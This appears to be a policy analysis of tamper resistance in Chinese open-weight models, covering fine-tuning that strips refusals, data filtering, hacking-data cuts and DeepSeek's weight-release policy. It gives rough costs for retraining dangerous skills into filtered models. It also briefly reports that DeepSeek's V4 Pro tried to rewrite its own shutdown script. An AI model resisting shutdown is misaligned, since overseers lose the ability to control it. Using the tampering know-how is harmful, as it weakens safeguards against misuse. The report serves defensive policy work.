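*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), another post from Hirundo, reports a similar finding for "decision models", small models that judge, for example, whether an AI system should answer a request. Many companies make them by retraining Qwen. Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of requests that differed in whether they concerned China. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserved restriction, Perplexity's model rated the China-related requests 16 points higher, and Cloudflare's rated them 15.8 points higher. An OpenAI decision model showed almost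 no difference. Perplexity had deliberately removed such restrictions from R1, so it clearly knew about the problem, but it still shipped a model that had inherited them.

Some slant may also come from pre-training data, and removing refusals would not correct it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes a study in *Nature* that further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy. A model trained on such material could answer every question and still repeat the official line. But if 6,400 articles are enough to create this slant, a similar number could presumably reverse it.

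Hirundo also claims that political training affects code. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times, changing only the client's name. At least one standard attack worked on 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. After Hirundo's edit, these gaps were no longer statistically significant, although another comparison still showed a significant gap.

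Hirundo takes this as proof that the flaw was in the weights and came from political training. It is plausible that the flaw was in the weights, since Hirundo ran the model itself. It is much less certain that political training caused it, because retraining could have made the model less sensitive to client names in general. Hirundo also tested only one model on one task, which it chose from 11 because the gap was clearest there, and it acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone introduced the flaw deliberately.

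### Removing refusals of harmful requests

Few measurements compare how often Chinese models refuse misuse requests before and after their weights are changed, though altered models are easy to find. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »*, reported for the French site Numerama that "uncensored" versions of Qwen 3.8 had spread across Hugging Face within days of its release. PulseAugur's *Qwen 3.6 27B model modified to reduce safety alignment*, a machine-written summary of a forum post, describes a project that cut one Qwen model's refusal rate from over 90% to under 10% with little loss of ability. The summary doesn't specify which requests the project used, so the figures are only a rough indication.

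Controlled studies of other models have found similar results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, using a small batch of examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the computation needed for such attacks as negligible.

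Nothing suggests that Chinese models are harder to alter than the models in those studies, but a direct test would still be worthwhile. It should measure the altered model's abilities as well as its refusals.

### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training comes late in a model's development and uses relatively few examples. By then, the model has learned whatever chemistry and programming its pre-training data contained. The developer rewards it for declining certain types of request, and it can learn to recognise and refuse these without forgetting anything. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who call this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

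The attacker therefore has much less to teach the model than the developer did. A model can learn to comply from a small number of examples and generalize to new requests.

The political results fit this account well. When R1 discussed a sensitive topic in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, it had the facts it omitted. Chinese models that usually deflect a question about Tiananmen sometimes answer it correctly.

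Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when no one intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. A company that adapts GLM to its own legal documents could end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, and it might never check whether this had happened.

This looks inconsistent with Hirundo's decision models, which kept Qwen's caution about China after other companies retrained it. The purpose of the retraining may explain the difference. Fine-tuning a chatbot usually rewards it for answering, which discourages refusals. A decision model learns to judge which requests to restrict, and Qwen's existing judgement helps it learn this.

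### Whether political and misuse refusals come off together

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing claims that it can remove a model's political refusals and keep its standard safety constraints. *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) announced a Qwen model modified in this way and published the code and data for testing both behaviors. In July 2026 the company did the same with two more models, according to *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored*. The company reports finding and removing the specific weights behind the political restrictions. Hirundo's patch for decision models reduced their bias about China by 46–82%, and the patched models still blocked harmful requests.

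GLM 5.2 readily criticises China in English, so it was unclear whether Zhipu trains political controls into its models' weights at all. If Multiverse found such restrictions in GLM 5.1, then Zhipu does, or at least did in that previous version.

All these claims come from vendors, but they are plausible. A model could recognise Chinese politics and weapons through separate parts of its weights, then use a common part to produce the refusal. An edit that stopped the model from recognising politics would leave the weapons refusals intact, while an edit to the common part would remove both. Multiverse and Hirundo were trying to preserve the misuse refusals, so they could check for damage and adjust. Their results don't show what happens when someone less careful edits a model.

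Whether removing a model's political refusals also removes its misuse refusals hardly matters for an attacker who wants a weapon, since they would go after the misuse refusals directly. It matters more for everyone else, including newspapers, researchers and foreign businesses with good reasons to want a model that will discuss Tiananmen. If the misuse refusals disappeared too, these legitimate edits would put more unguarded models into circulation, and a company that tested only political answers wouldn't notice. Chinese censorship would then weaken safeguards against dangers that the filing standard doesn't list, by creating demand for uncensored versions.

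Researchers could test this with fairly modest resources. They would remove a model's political refusals without trying to preserve its other behavior, and measure how often it refuses misuse requests before and after. They would then repeat the experiment in reverse, removing the misuse refusals and measuring the political ones.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge, an alternative is to keep it from learning that knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some trained on the full data, and others on data that excluded text related to biological threats.

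The filter first searched each document for terms from a list of biology keywords and passed any document with too few of them, which cleared about 91% of the documents. The stricter version dropped all the remaining documents. In the gentler version, a small language model read the remaining documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

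The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Many of these questions contain clues to the answer, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities seemed unaffected.

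The team then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

The comparison safeguards did badly even without an attacker. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same retraining. The team left out TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. Other researchers had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's unrelated abilities.

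### What filtering doesn't stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

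How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. The researchers argue that the model adds little, because anyone who can find the right paper could read it. That argument is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine the results for someone who wouldn't understand them.

The attack was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A much larger model would cost more to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't a lot, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle is the training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge. Collecting actual weapons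 knowledge would take rarer expertise.

Filtering training data works for facts, but much less well for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology. Hacking falls somewhere between facts and behaviour, because the details of a particular software flaw are facts but much of the skill is ordinary programming.

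The researchers went further and tried teaching the model false biology, but this failed. The false documents often improved its scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because they made it more familiar with the subject in general.

### Later results, and the problem of size

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refined the method by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. It tested this on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo the filtering as to undo unlearning, in which the developer tries to erase knowledge after pre-training. The advantage over unlearning grew with model size. However, whichever safeguard was used, larger models also needed less retraining to undo it, relative to the computing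 power used to train them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to strengthen filtering. They also used medicine as the test topic, and removed the documents most closely related to it, up to 20% of the training text. At every fiftieth step of pre-training, they adjusted the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Afterwards they retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

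| Safeguard | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone did. It caused very little damage to the model's general ability, but made it somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

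These are still small amounts of text. Two million tokens is perhaps fifteen novels, and the plain filter failed after about one. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer hard questions about their content. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the one with plain document filtering. By the end, it no longer scored lower than the model with finer filtering.

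The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 80 times as many, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many. Larger models might be better at working out missing facts from the science they do know, which would make filtering less useful. They might also separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary knowledge more cleanly, which is one explanation Glarou and Jaggi offer for why suppression improved with size. Experiments on small models can't settle this, and outsiders can't add filtering to weights that a company has already published. Testing it would require pre-training a very large model on filtered data, which only a handful of open-weight developers, including these four, could afford to do.

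## Developers' own measures: filtered training data and release conditions

In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each cut hacking material from the training data of a new model. Outsiders can't test this kind of filtering on a very large model unless they can afford to train one. On 3 December, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its weights. The filing standard doesn't require any of these measures, because its list of risks doesn't include hacking or weapons. The measures are therefore good evidence of what Chinese developers will do about misuse when content rules don't require them to act.

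### Earlier promises, and Zhipu's record

In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close government ties, published voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models' capabilities. The promises are general and barely address open weights. A company can keep its promises on testing and openness by trying trick prompts on a model and reporting the results honestly, without checking how the model behaves after someone retrains it.

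In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

The safety evidence in Zhipu's technical reports is much thinner than that. It is mainly GLM-4.5's score on a multiple-choice test, which doesn't show how much danger the company would accept. Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.4 is more encouraging. It gave access first to subscribers to its coding service and to other developers only after a safety assessment, so it had time to find problems while it could still switch the model off. But its promise to release the weights "responsibly" doesn't specify what result would make it withhold them. *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful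 AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026) names Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as companies that recently disclosed measures against misuse, but doesn't mention Zhipu.

### Cutting hacking from the training data

Tencent announced its open model Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to "defensive" content. Tencent filtered out exploit development (writing programs that take advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

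All of these have legitimate uses. For example, analysts reverse-engineer malware to find out what it does. So the filter probably makes Hy4 less useful to defenders too, even though Tencent kept the material it considered defensive.

Less is public about the other two cuts. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written Swedish digest of other outlets' reporting, describes Moonshot's change to Kimi K3.1 Pro as similar to Tencent's and slightly earlier. EFE (2026), the Spanish news agency, reports that Alibaba removed training data from Qwen4-Max to limit cyberattacks while keeping the model's defensive functions.

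| Model | Material removed | Are the weights out? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Hacking data | Yes, since early November |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | Exploit development, reverse engineering, penetration testing | Unclear |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Data aimed at boosting attack skills | No |

It is unclear whether Hy4 has been released, because press accounts conflict. On 4 November, Reuters described the model as released and open-source, but Techkoll cites an article published five days later in which The Decoder called it a forthcoming open-weight model. Techkoll also lists the publication dates of the weights and of Tencent's safety report as unknown.

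Alibaba filtered the training data for Qwen4-Max, the model where filtering adds the least protection against tampering, because nobody outside the company can retrain it and Alibaba can put a separate filter in front of it. Filtering the data would matter more in the smaller Qwen4 models. Alibaba opened one of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to a headline on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Downloaders get some of the benefit if Alibaba trained it on the same filtered data, but may get none if it used different data. Alibaba has also published datasets meant to lower the risk of models helping with weapons. How much these help against tampering depends on their use. A dataset that helps developers find and remove dangerous documents could make a model harder to misuse after retraining, while one that teaches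 refusals would add a safeguard that attackers can easily undo.

### Did the cuts work?

Techkoll, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Tencent removed Hy4's ability to hack. Reuters' report supports a weaker claim, that Tencent removed data that teaches hacking. The model may still be able to work out some attacks from ordinary programming knowledge. Reuters gives no test scores for Hy4, and Techkoll lists the harm to the companies' competitiveness as unknown.

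A developer could get better evidence by copying the design of *Deep Ignorance*. It would train two small models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and give both the same tests of hacking and ordinary programming. Comparing their scores would show how much the filter reduced hacking ability and how much ordinary programming ability was lost as a side effect. The developer would then retrain the filtered model on hacking material and record how much retraining it took to close the gap in hacking scores.

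For Kimi, an easier check would be for the British and American institutes to give K3.1 Pro the same two hacking exercises they gave Kimi K3 in July. A lower score would be strong evidence that Moonshot's cut worked. Even an unchanged score would be some evidence, because a newer model would normally do better.

FAR.AI's best jailbreaks got past K3.1 Pro's refusals almost every time. An attacker using them is limited mainly by what the model can do, so it matters a lot whether the skill is really missing.

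An attacker could try to train the skill back into the model. The *Deep Ignorance* attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model took 34 chip-hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. If the same amount of text were enough and the compute needed rose in proportion to size, the attack would take about 14,000 chip-hours, or roughly $40,000 at $3 an hour. This estimate is very rough. Large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token, which would lower the cost, while spreading the work over many chips would raise it. If the true figure is close to this, the cost would stop a hobbyist but would be a minor expense for a state or a well-funded criminal gang.

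The attacker would also find material more easily than in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues saw finding it as the main obstacle. Security researchers publish working exploits, solutions to hacking competitions and free courses, largely so that defenders can learn from them. A developer can filter all of this out of a model's training data, but anyone can download it and train the model on it later.

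The best evidence for data filtering comes from biology, but the companies seem to have started with hacking, where retraining can probably undo filtering most easily. Tencent's statement on Hy4 mentions the risks of both cyber and biological capabilities, but the removed subjects that Reuters lists are all about hacking. Moonshot clearly hadn't removed biology from Kimi K3's training data.

According to Techkoll, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vinces Yao Shunyu, justifies treating biology and cybersecurity differently on the grounds that attack and defence are harder to separate in biology. Yao wants a mix of open and closed models so that more people can use AI for defence. He cites a break-in at Hugging Face, where American closed models such as Claude refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so the company used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to read its logs.

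This is a good argument against crude refusals and for having open models available, but it also raises a doubt about Tencent's own filter. A model has to know something about intrusions to explain what an intruder's commands did. If Hy4's training data included nothing on reverse engineering or penetration testing, the model might answer the request and still do the job worse than GLM-5.2. A fairly inexpensive test on real attack logs could settle whether Tencent's "defensive" material makes up for that.

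Older weights limit what filtering training data can achieve. People still have copies of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, with whatever hacking knowledge those models had, and an attacker can use them instead of a filtered model. Filtering a new model can therefore only deny attackers its improvement over the last unfiltered one. That benefit grows each year as models get better, provided that the companies keep filtering.

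### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December, DeepSeek posted the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website, a 12-page document describing its procedure for deciding which models to publish. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

The policy covers four risk areas. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains three of them in some detail:

- cyberattacks, mainly a model's ability to carry out large-scale ones
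- chemical and biological risks, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, obtain, spread or use such weapons
- harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or people who make important decisions

The fourth is loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek uses the term to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. It includes a model copying itself, deceiving people, seeking power or building other AI systems on its own.

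This list has very little in common with the 31 risks in the filing standard, and it has no heading for subversion, separatism or the national image. DeepSeek still has to train for those subjects when it files a service, but it evidently handles dangerous capabilities through a separate process with its own tests.

For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then compare the model with both the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models, and assign it a tier for that area. A model that is highly capable in chemistry, for example, doesn't get a more lenient tier there because it is mediocre in other areas.

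| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, committee approval and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; committee approval |

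Before any release of weights, the evaluators also run a guardrail-free evaluation, testing the model in all four areas with the service-layer filters off. DeepSeek approves hosted services separately, as ChinaTechNews explains, so it can offer a model through its website and API while keeping the weights closed. A staged release probably has to start with the hosted service, since the company can't recall published weights.

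If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people approves releases at L2 and L3. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of the teams that release them. But the committee includes people from the model and product teams, who have an interest in seeing their work released.

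### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores it out of 100 in each area. The numbers below are invented, and the real process relies on expert judgement instead of a single score.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 80 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 70 | 85 | 65 | L1 |
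| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 75 | 78 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 70 | 35 | L1 |

The L3 result in manipulation delays the release of the weights. DeepSeek would first have to show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its red line, or change the model. If it retrained the model and the manipulation score fell to 70, the model would be L2 in two areas and L1 in the others. DeepSeek would then analyse both L2 areas against the red lines, apply its safeguards and ask the committee for approval.

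Suppose the committee delays the release because it is worried about hacking. Three months later, a competitor publishes an open-weight model that scores 65 on cyberattacks and 72 on manipulation. DeepSeek's model then drops to L1 in every area, even though it is as dangerous as before. The company can now publish it after an ordinary evaluation, without asking the committee.

There is a reasonable argument for this. If attackers can already download a model that scores 65, a second one that scores 60 gives them little new. DeepSeek would lose customers and influence by withholding its model, with almost no gain in safety. 程 reports that the policy tells evaluators to record a model's marginal contribution to a risk, which reflects the same reasoning.

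But the argument only works if the other model is as easy to misuse. An attacker might find DeepSeek's model cheaper to run, easier to retrain or less likely to refuse, even if its top score is lower. A series of releases, each slightly better than the last, can also add up to a large change even though no single release adds much. Under the policy, evaluators must also record this cumulative contribution, but the tiers depend only on the comparison with other models.

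If DeepSeek counts every open model that people can still download, the threshold for L2, where its extra conditions apply, can also only rise. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but that didn't lower the threshold because Kimi K3 is still available. One careless release by any company could raise it permanently.

The L3 threshold also moves with the leading closed models. If those improve faster than DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's models could become much more dangerous in absolute terms without ever reaching L3. The red-line analysis is meant to catch this, since red lines are based on harm rather than rank, but it is required only for models at L2 or above.

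The release conditions would probably have posed few obstacles to DeepSeek's recent models. Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro weaker than the best open models in every area, so it would be L1 in all of them. Its poor resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't change its tier. The conditions would start to matter once DeepSeek's models match the best open models.

### Where the red lines come from

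DeepSeek took its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* 2.0, according to 观察者网. Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that tested V4 Pro, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the framework as a voluntary guide for companies that build advanced models. It is separate from the similarly named *AI Safety Governance Framework* 2.0, the guidance from the standards committee TC260.

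The first edition, from July 2025, had two kinds of threshold. A yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. Version 2.0 has five red lines across the four risk areas, according to 观察者网's description of DeepSeek's use of it. Each defines the danger by the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible.

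In the attack on a hospital, the environment might be an agent with internet access and tools for running code. The source of the threat might be a criminal with little technical skill. The enabling capability would be finding a flaw in the hospital's software and exploiting it without expert help. If any of these is missing, the attack is much less likely to succeed.

When DeepSeek hosts a model, it can control the environment by limiting the tools, the user by banning a criminal's account, and the capability by training the model differently. Once it publishes the weights, it can't control the environment or the user, which leaves only the capability. A red-line analysis of open weights therefore has to assume that some users are malicious, have whatever tools they want, and in some cases know how to retrain a model. This is a strong argument for filtering training data and for relying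 little on refusals.

It isn't clear that DeepSeek's analysis makes those assumptions. ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. In the passage Faisal quotes, DeepSeek needs only "an internally documented margin of safety" to publish an L3 model. Two evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show a big enough margin, and nobody outside the company could check which of them was right.

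Faisal also reports that DeepSeek describes the red lines as prudential commitments that will change as expert opinion does. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, since nobody knows how high a model must score on a biology test before it makes a weapon more likely. But a company under commercial pressure can use the same flexibility to justify a release to itself.

Concordia is also in a slightly awkward position, because it co-wrote the red lines and DeepSeek paid it to test a model on the same kinds of risk. The results would be easier to trust if a second assessor, not involved in the framework, also tested the model.

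### Does the policy require tests on altered weights?

In a guardrail-free evaluation, DeepSeek removes the filter around the model but does not change the weights. 程 and 观察者网 describe the policy in the most detail, and neither mentions a test in which evaluators retrain the model as an attacker would, although 观察者网 notes that users can modify a model once they have the weights. The evaluation therefore covers people who run the downloaded model unchanged, but apparently not those who first spend a day removing its refusals.

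The size of this gap depends on what the evaluators measure. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for help with an attack, but could complete the attack if it complied. If the evaluators count refusals, they will find the model fairly safe, but that finding would be worthless after a few hundred steps of retraining, when the model might refuse almost nothing. If they instead bypass the refusals and test the model's skill at the attack, they get a reasonable picture of what an attacker would have after retraining.

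The tiers are fairly sound in this respect because they compare what models can do. A model shouldn't get a lower tier for behaving safely, provided that refusals don't lower its test scores. The later steps are more of a concern, because there DeepSeek also considers whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability and whether safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. 第一财经 reports that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive and tends to do so and one that can deceive but doesn't tend to. This distinction is fair for a hosted model but much less reassuring for open weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies far more easily than it can teach new skills.

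Retraining can also add skills. A model just short of L2 in hacking might reach it after someone trains it on a few thousand good exploits. DeepSeek could deal with both problems by giving a small internal team a fixed budget, say a week and a few thousand chip-hours, to make the model as dangerous as possible. The evaluators would then assign the tier based on the altered model. The expense would be fairly small for a company that has just trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

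The part of the policy closest to tamper resistance is an L2 condition that requires DeepSeek to apply its safeguards strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. This ranks data filtering and refusal training above a service-layer filter. It is a real change for DeepSeek, which had earlier advised people running R1 to add a filter.

It is still a preference, and "after release" could mean two different things. DeepSeek may mean only that a safeguard works on the downloaded model as shipped, which ordinary refusal training achieves. Or it may mean that an attacker can't remove the safeguard in an afternoon, and almost nothing in common use meets that standard except leaving knowledge out of the training data.

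程 reports that DeepSeek reviews the sources of its pre-training data, cleans and filters the text, and then trains the model further on labelled examples. Tencent filtered out hacking material, but 程 doesn't specify whether DeepSeek filters out hacking or weapons material. The filing standard already requires most of the measures 程 describes, for other reasons.

For open weights, the policy adds model cards, technical reports where appropriate, and licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. After release, DeepSeek monitors public reports and research about the model and takes complaints through a contact channel. Model cards help honest companies deploy a model safely, and monitoring could improve the next release, but neither prevents tampering. The licence terms are harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's usual MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use a model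 for. DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or change the licence, and the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

### The withdrawn document

On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the policy, 观察者网 noticed that it had disappeared from the company's website. The outlet relied on copies social media users had saved, and reported no explanation from DeepSeek. A day later, ChinaTechNews described the policy as current and didn't mention the withdrawal. It is unclear whether the policy is back on the website.

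DeepSeek may have taken the summary off the website because it found a mistake or wanted to revise the wording after headlines suggested that it was giving up on open models. Or someone in the company or the government may have objected to the content. No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others, and DeepSeek may still be using the policy.

DeepSeek's withdrawal of the policy weakens its commitment. No regulator enforces the policy, so the main consequence of breaking it would be embarrassment, and DeepSeek can now say that the text was a draft. Even before the withdrawal, Yicai (第一财经) questioned whether companies would keep their own safety promises when these conflicted with commercial interests.

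The next major release should show whether DeepSeek is following the policy. Each model card is supposed to state that the company evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarize the results and give the reasons for publishing. If V4.1-Pro is released with open weights and its model card includes this statement, DeepSeek is probably following the policy. If the model card omits it, the withdrawal was probably more than a correction.

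### What prompted these measures

The filing rules don't explain the timing well. They had applied for three years when the companies made their cuts, and neither Tencent's statement on Hy4 nor EFE's summary of the Qwen4-Max launch mentions them. The government's non-binding guidance doesn't explain the cuts well either. A company following TC260's framework would have filtered out weapons data first, but these companies started with hacking.

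Hacking incidents are a much better explanation for the cut. Reuters notes that Tencent released Hy4 after a string of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. Techkoll, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that leading Chinese companies began restricting their open models after incidents that involved both American and Chinese firms. Tencent says it recognises the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and wants to train and release models more responsibly. Companies usually say something like this, but the cut does match the risk of cyberattacks that was in the news.

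DeepSeek's motives are less clear. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy came about a week after Concordia reported that V4 Pro had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. Faisal mentions the talks on AI safety between American and Chinese officials in September. Neither source establishes that these events led to the policy, and a policy of this kind probably takes longer than a week to write.

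The policy's wording suggests some foreign influence. "Systemic risk" is the European Union AI Act's term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for these models covers nearly the same four areas. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European regulators and customers in mind, but it could also have taken the four areas from the Concordia framework.

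Chinese regulation also seems to have shaped DeepSeek's committee, though not through the content rules. Since December 2023, China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology have required organisations doing ethically sensitive research to set up a review committee with at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has a matching name and the same minimum size. The company appears to have taken a body that Chinese research rules already called for and given it power over the release of weights.

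Fear of future regulation could matter more to developers than any existing rule. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the next of his four points, for keeping AI secure and controllable. A developer whose business depends on open weights has good reason to show that it can manage the risks before officials decide to do so themselves. If this is part of the motive, developers need to satisfy a regulator who wants to see a credible procedure. A filtered dataset or an ethics committee may be enough for that, whether or not the safeguards survive retraining.

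## What would make these developers adopt tamper resistance

The filtered datasets and release procedures of late 2026 seem to have cost their developers fairly little, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a lasting safeguard meant losing sales. Predicting that requires reasoning from incentives, which assumes that a developer behaves like an ordinary business. The prediction will be unreliable if the founders care more about safety or openness than profit alone would justify.

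### A test for adoption

A developer has a commercial reason to adopt a tamper-resistant, or durable, safeguard when:

penalties avoided + market access gained > training cost + lost capability + lost demand from customers who fine-tune

Each term is a sum of money over the life of one model. Penalties include fines, suspended services, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of a harsher law later. A benefit counts only if no cheaper measure would bring it, so if a keyword filter satisfies the regulator, a durable safeguard avoids no further penalty. Harm to a hospital on another continent counts only if somebody makes the developer pay for it.

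Suppose a durable safeguard against hacking would cost a developer $60 million. The table compares three sets of rules. All the figures are invented.

| $ million (invented) | Rules on services only | Voluntary norm | Release licence that tests altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties avoided | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Market access gained | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| Training cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost capability | 30 | 30 | 30 |
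| Lost demand from customers who fine-tune | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Net result | −60 | −25 | +40 |

When the rules cover only hosted services, the developer can comply with refusal training and a filter, so the durable safeguard earns nothing.

Under the voluntary norm, the safeguard brings in $15 million of business from cautious customers. It also halves, from 10% to 5%, the chance of a law that would cost the developer $400 million, which is worth $20 million. These benefits total $35 million, less than the safeguard costs. If the developer instead removed only material on biological weapons, it would spend $8 million and get $12 million of the same benefits, for a gain of $4 million. A voluntary norm can therefore be enough for a cheap safeguard even when it isn't enough for an expensive one.

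Under the licence, a developer that refuses to adopt tamper resistance can no longer publish the model's weights. The $100 million is how much more the developer would earn by publishing than by selling access to a closed model, and the penalties are zero because staying closed is legal. If publishing were worth only $50 million more, the developer would be $10 million better off staying closed. A strict licence may therefore lead to fewer open models rather than open models with more durable safeguards.

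### What a durable safeguard costs

The training cost is probably the smallest of the three. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, which would come to under $1 million on a $100 million training run. But the developer has to filter before pre-training starts. If it decides to filter afterwards, it must repeat the run, so in practice it can make this choice only once per generation of models.

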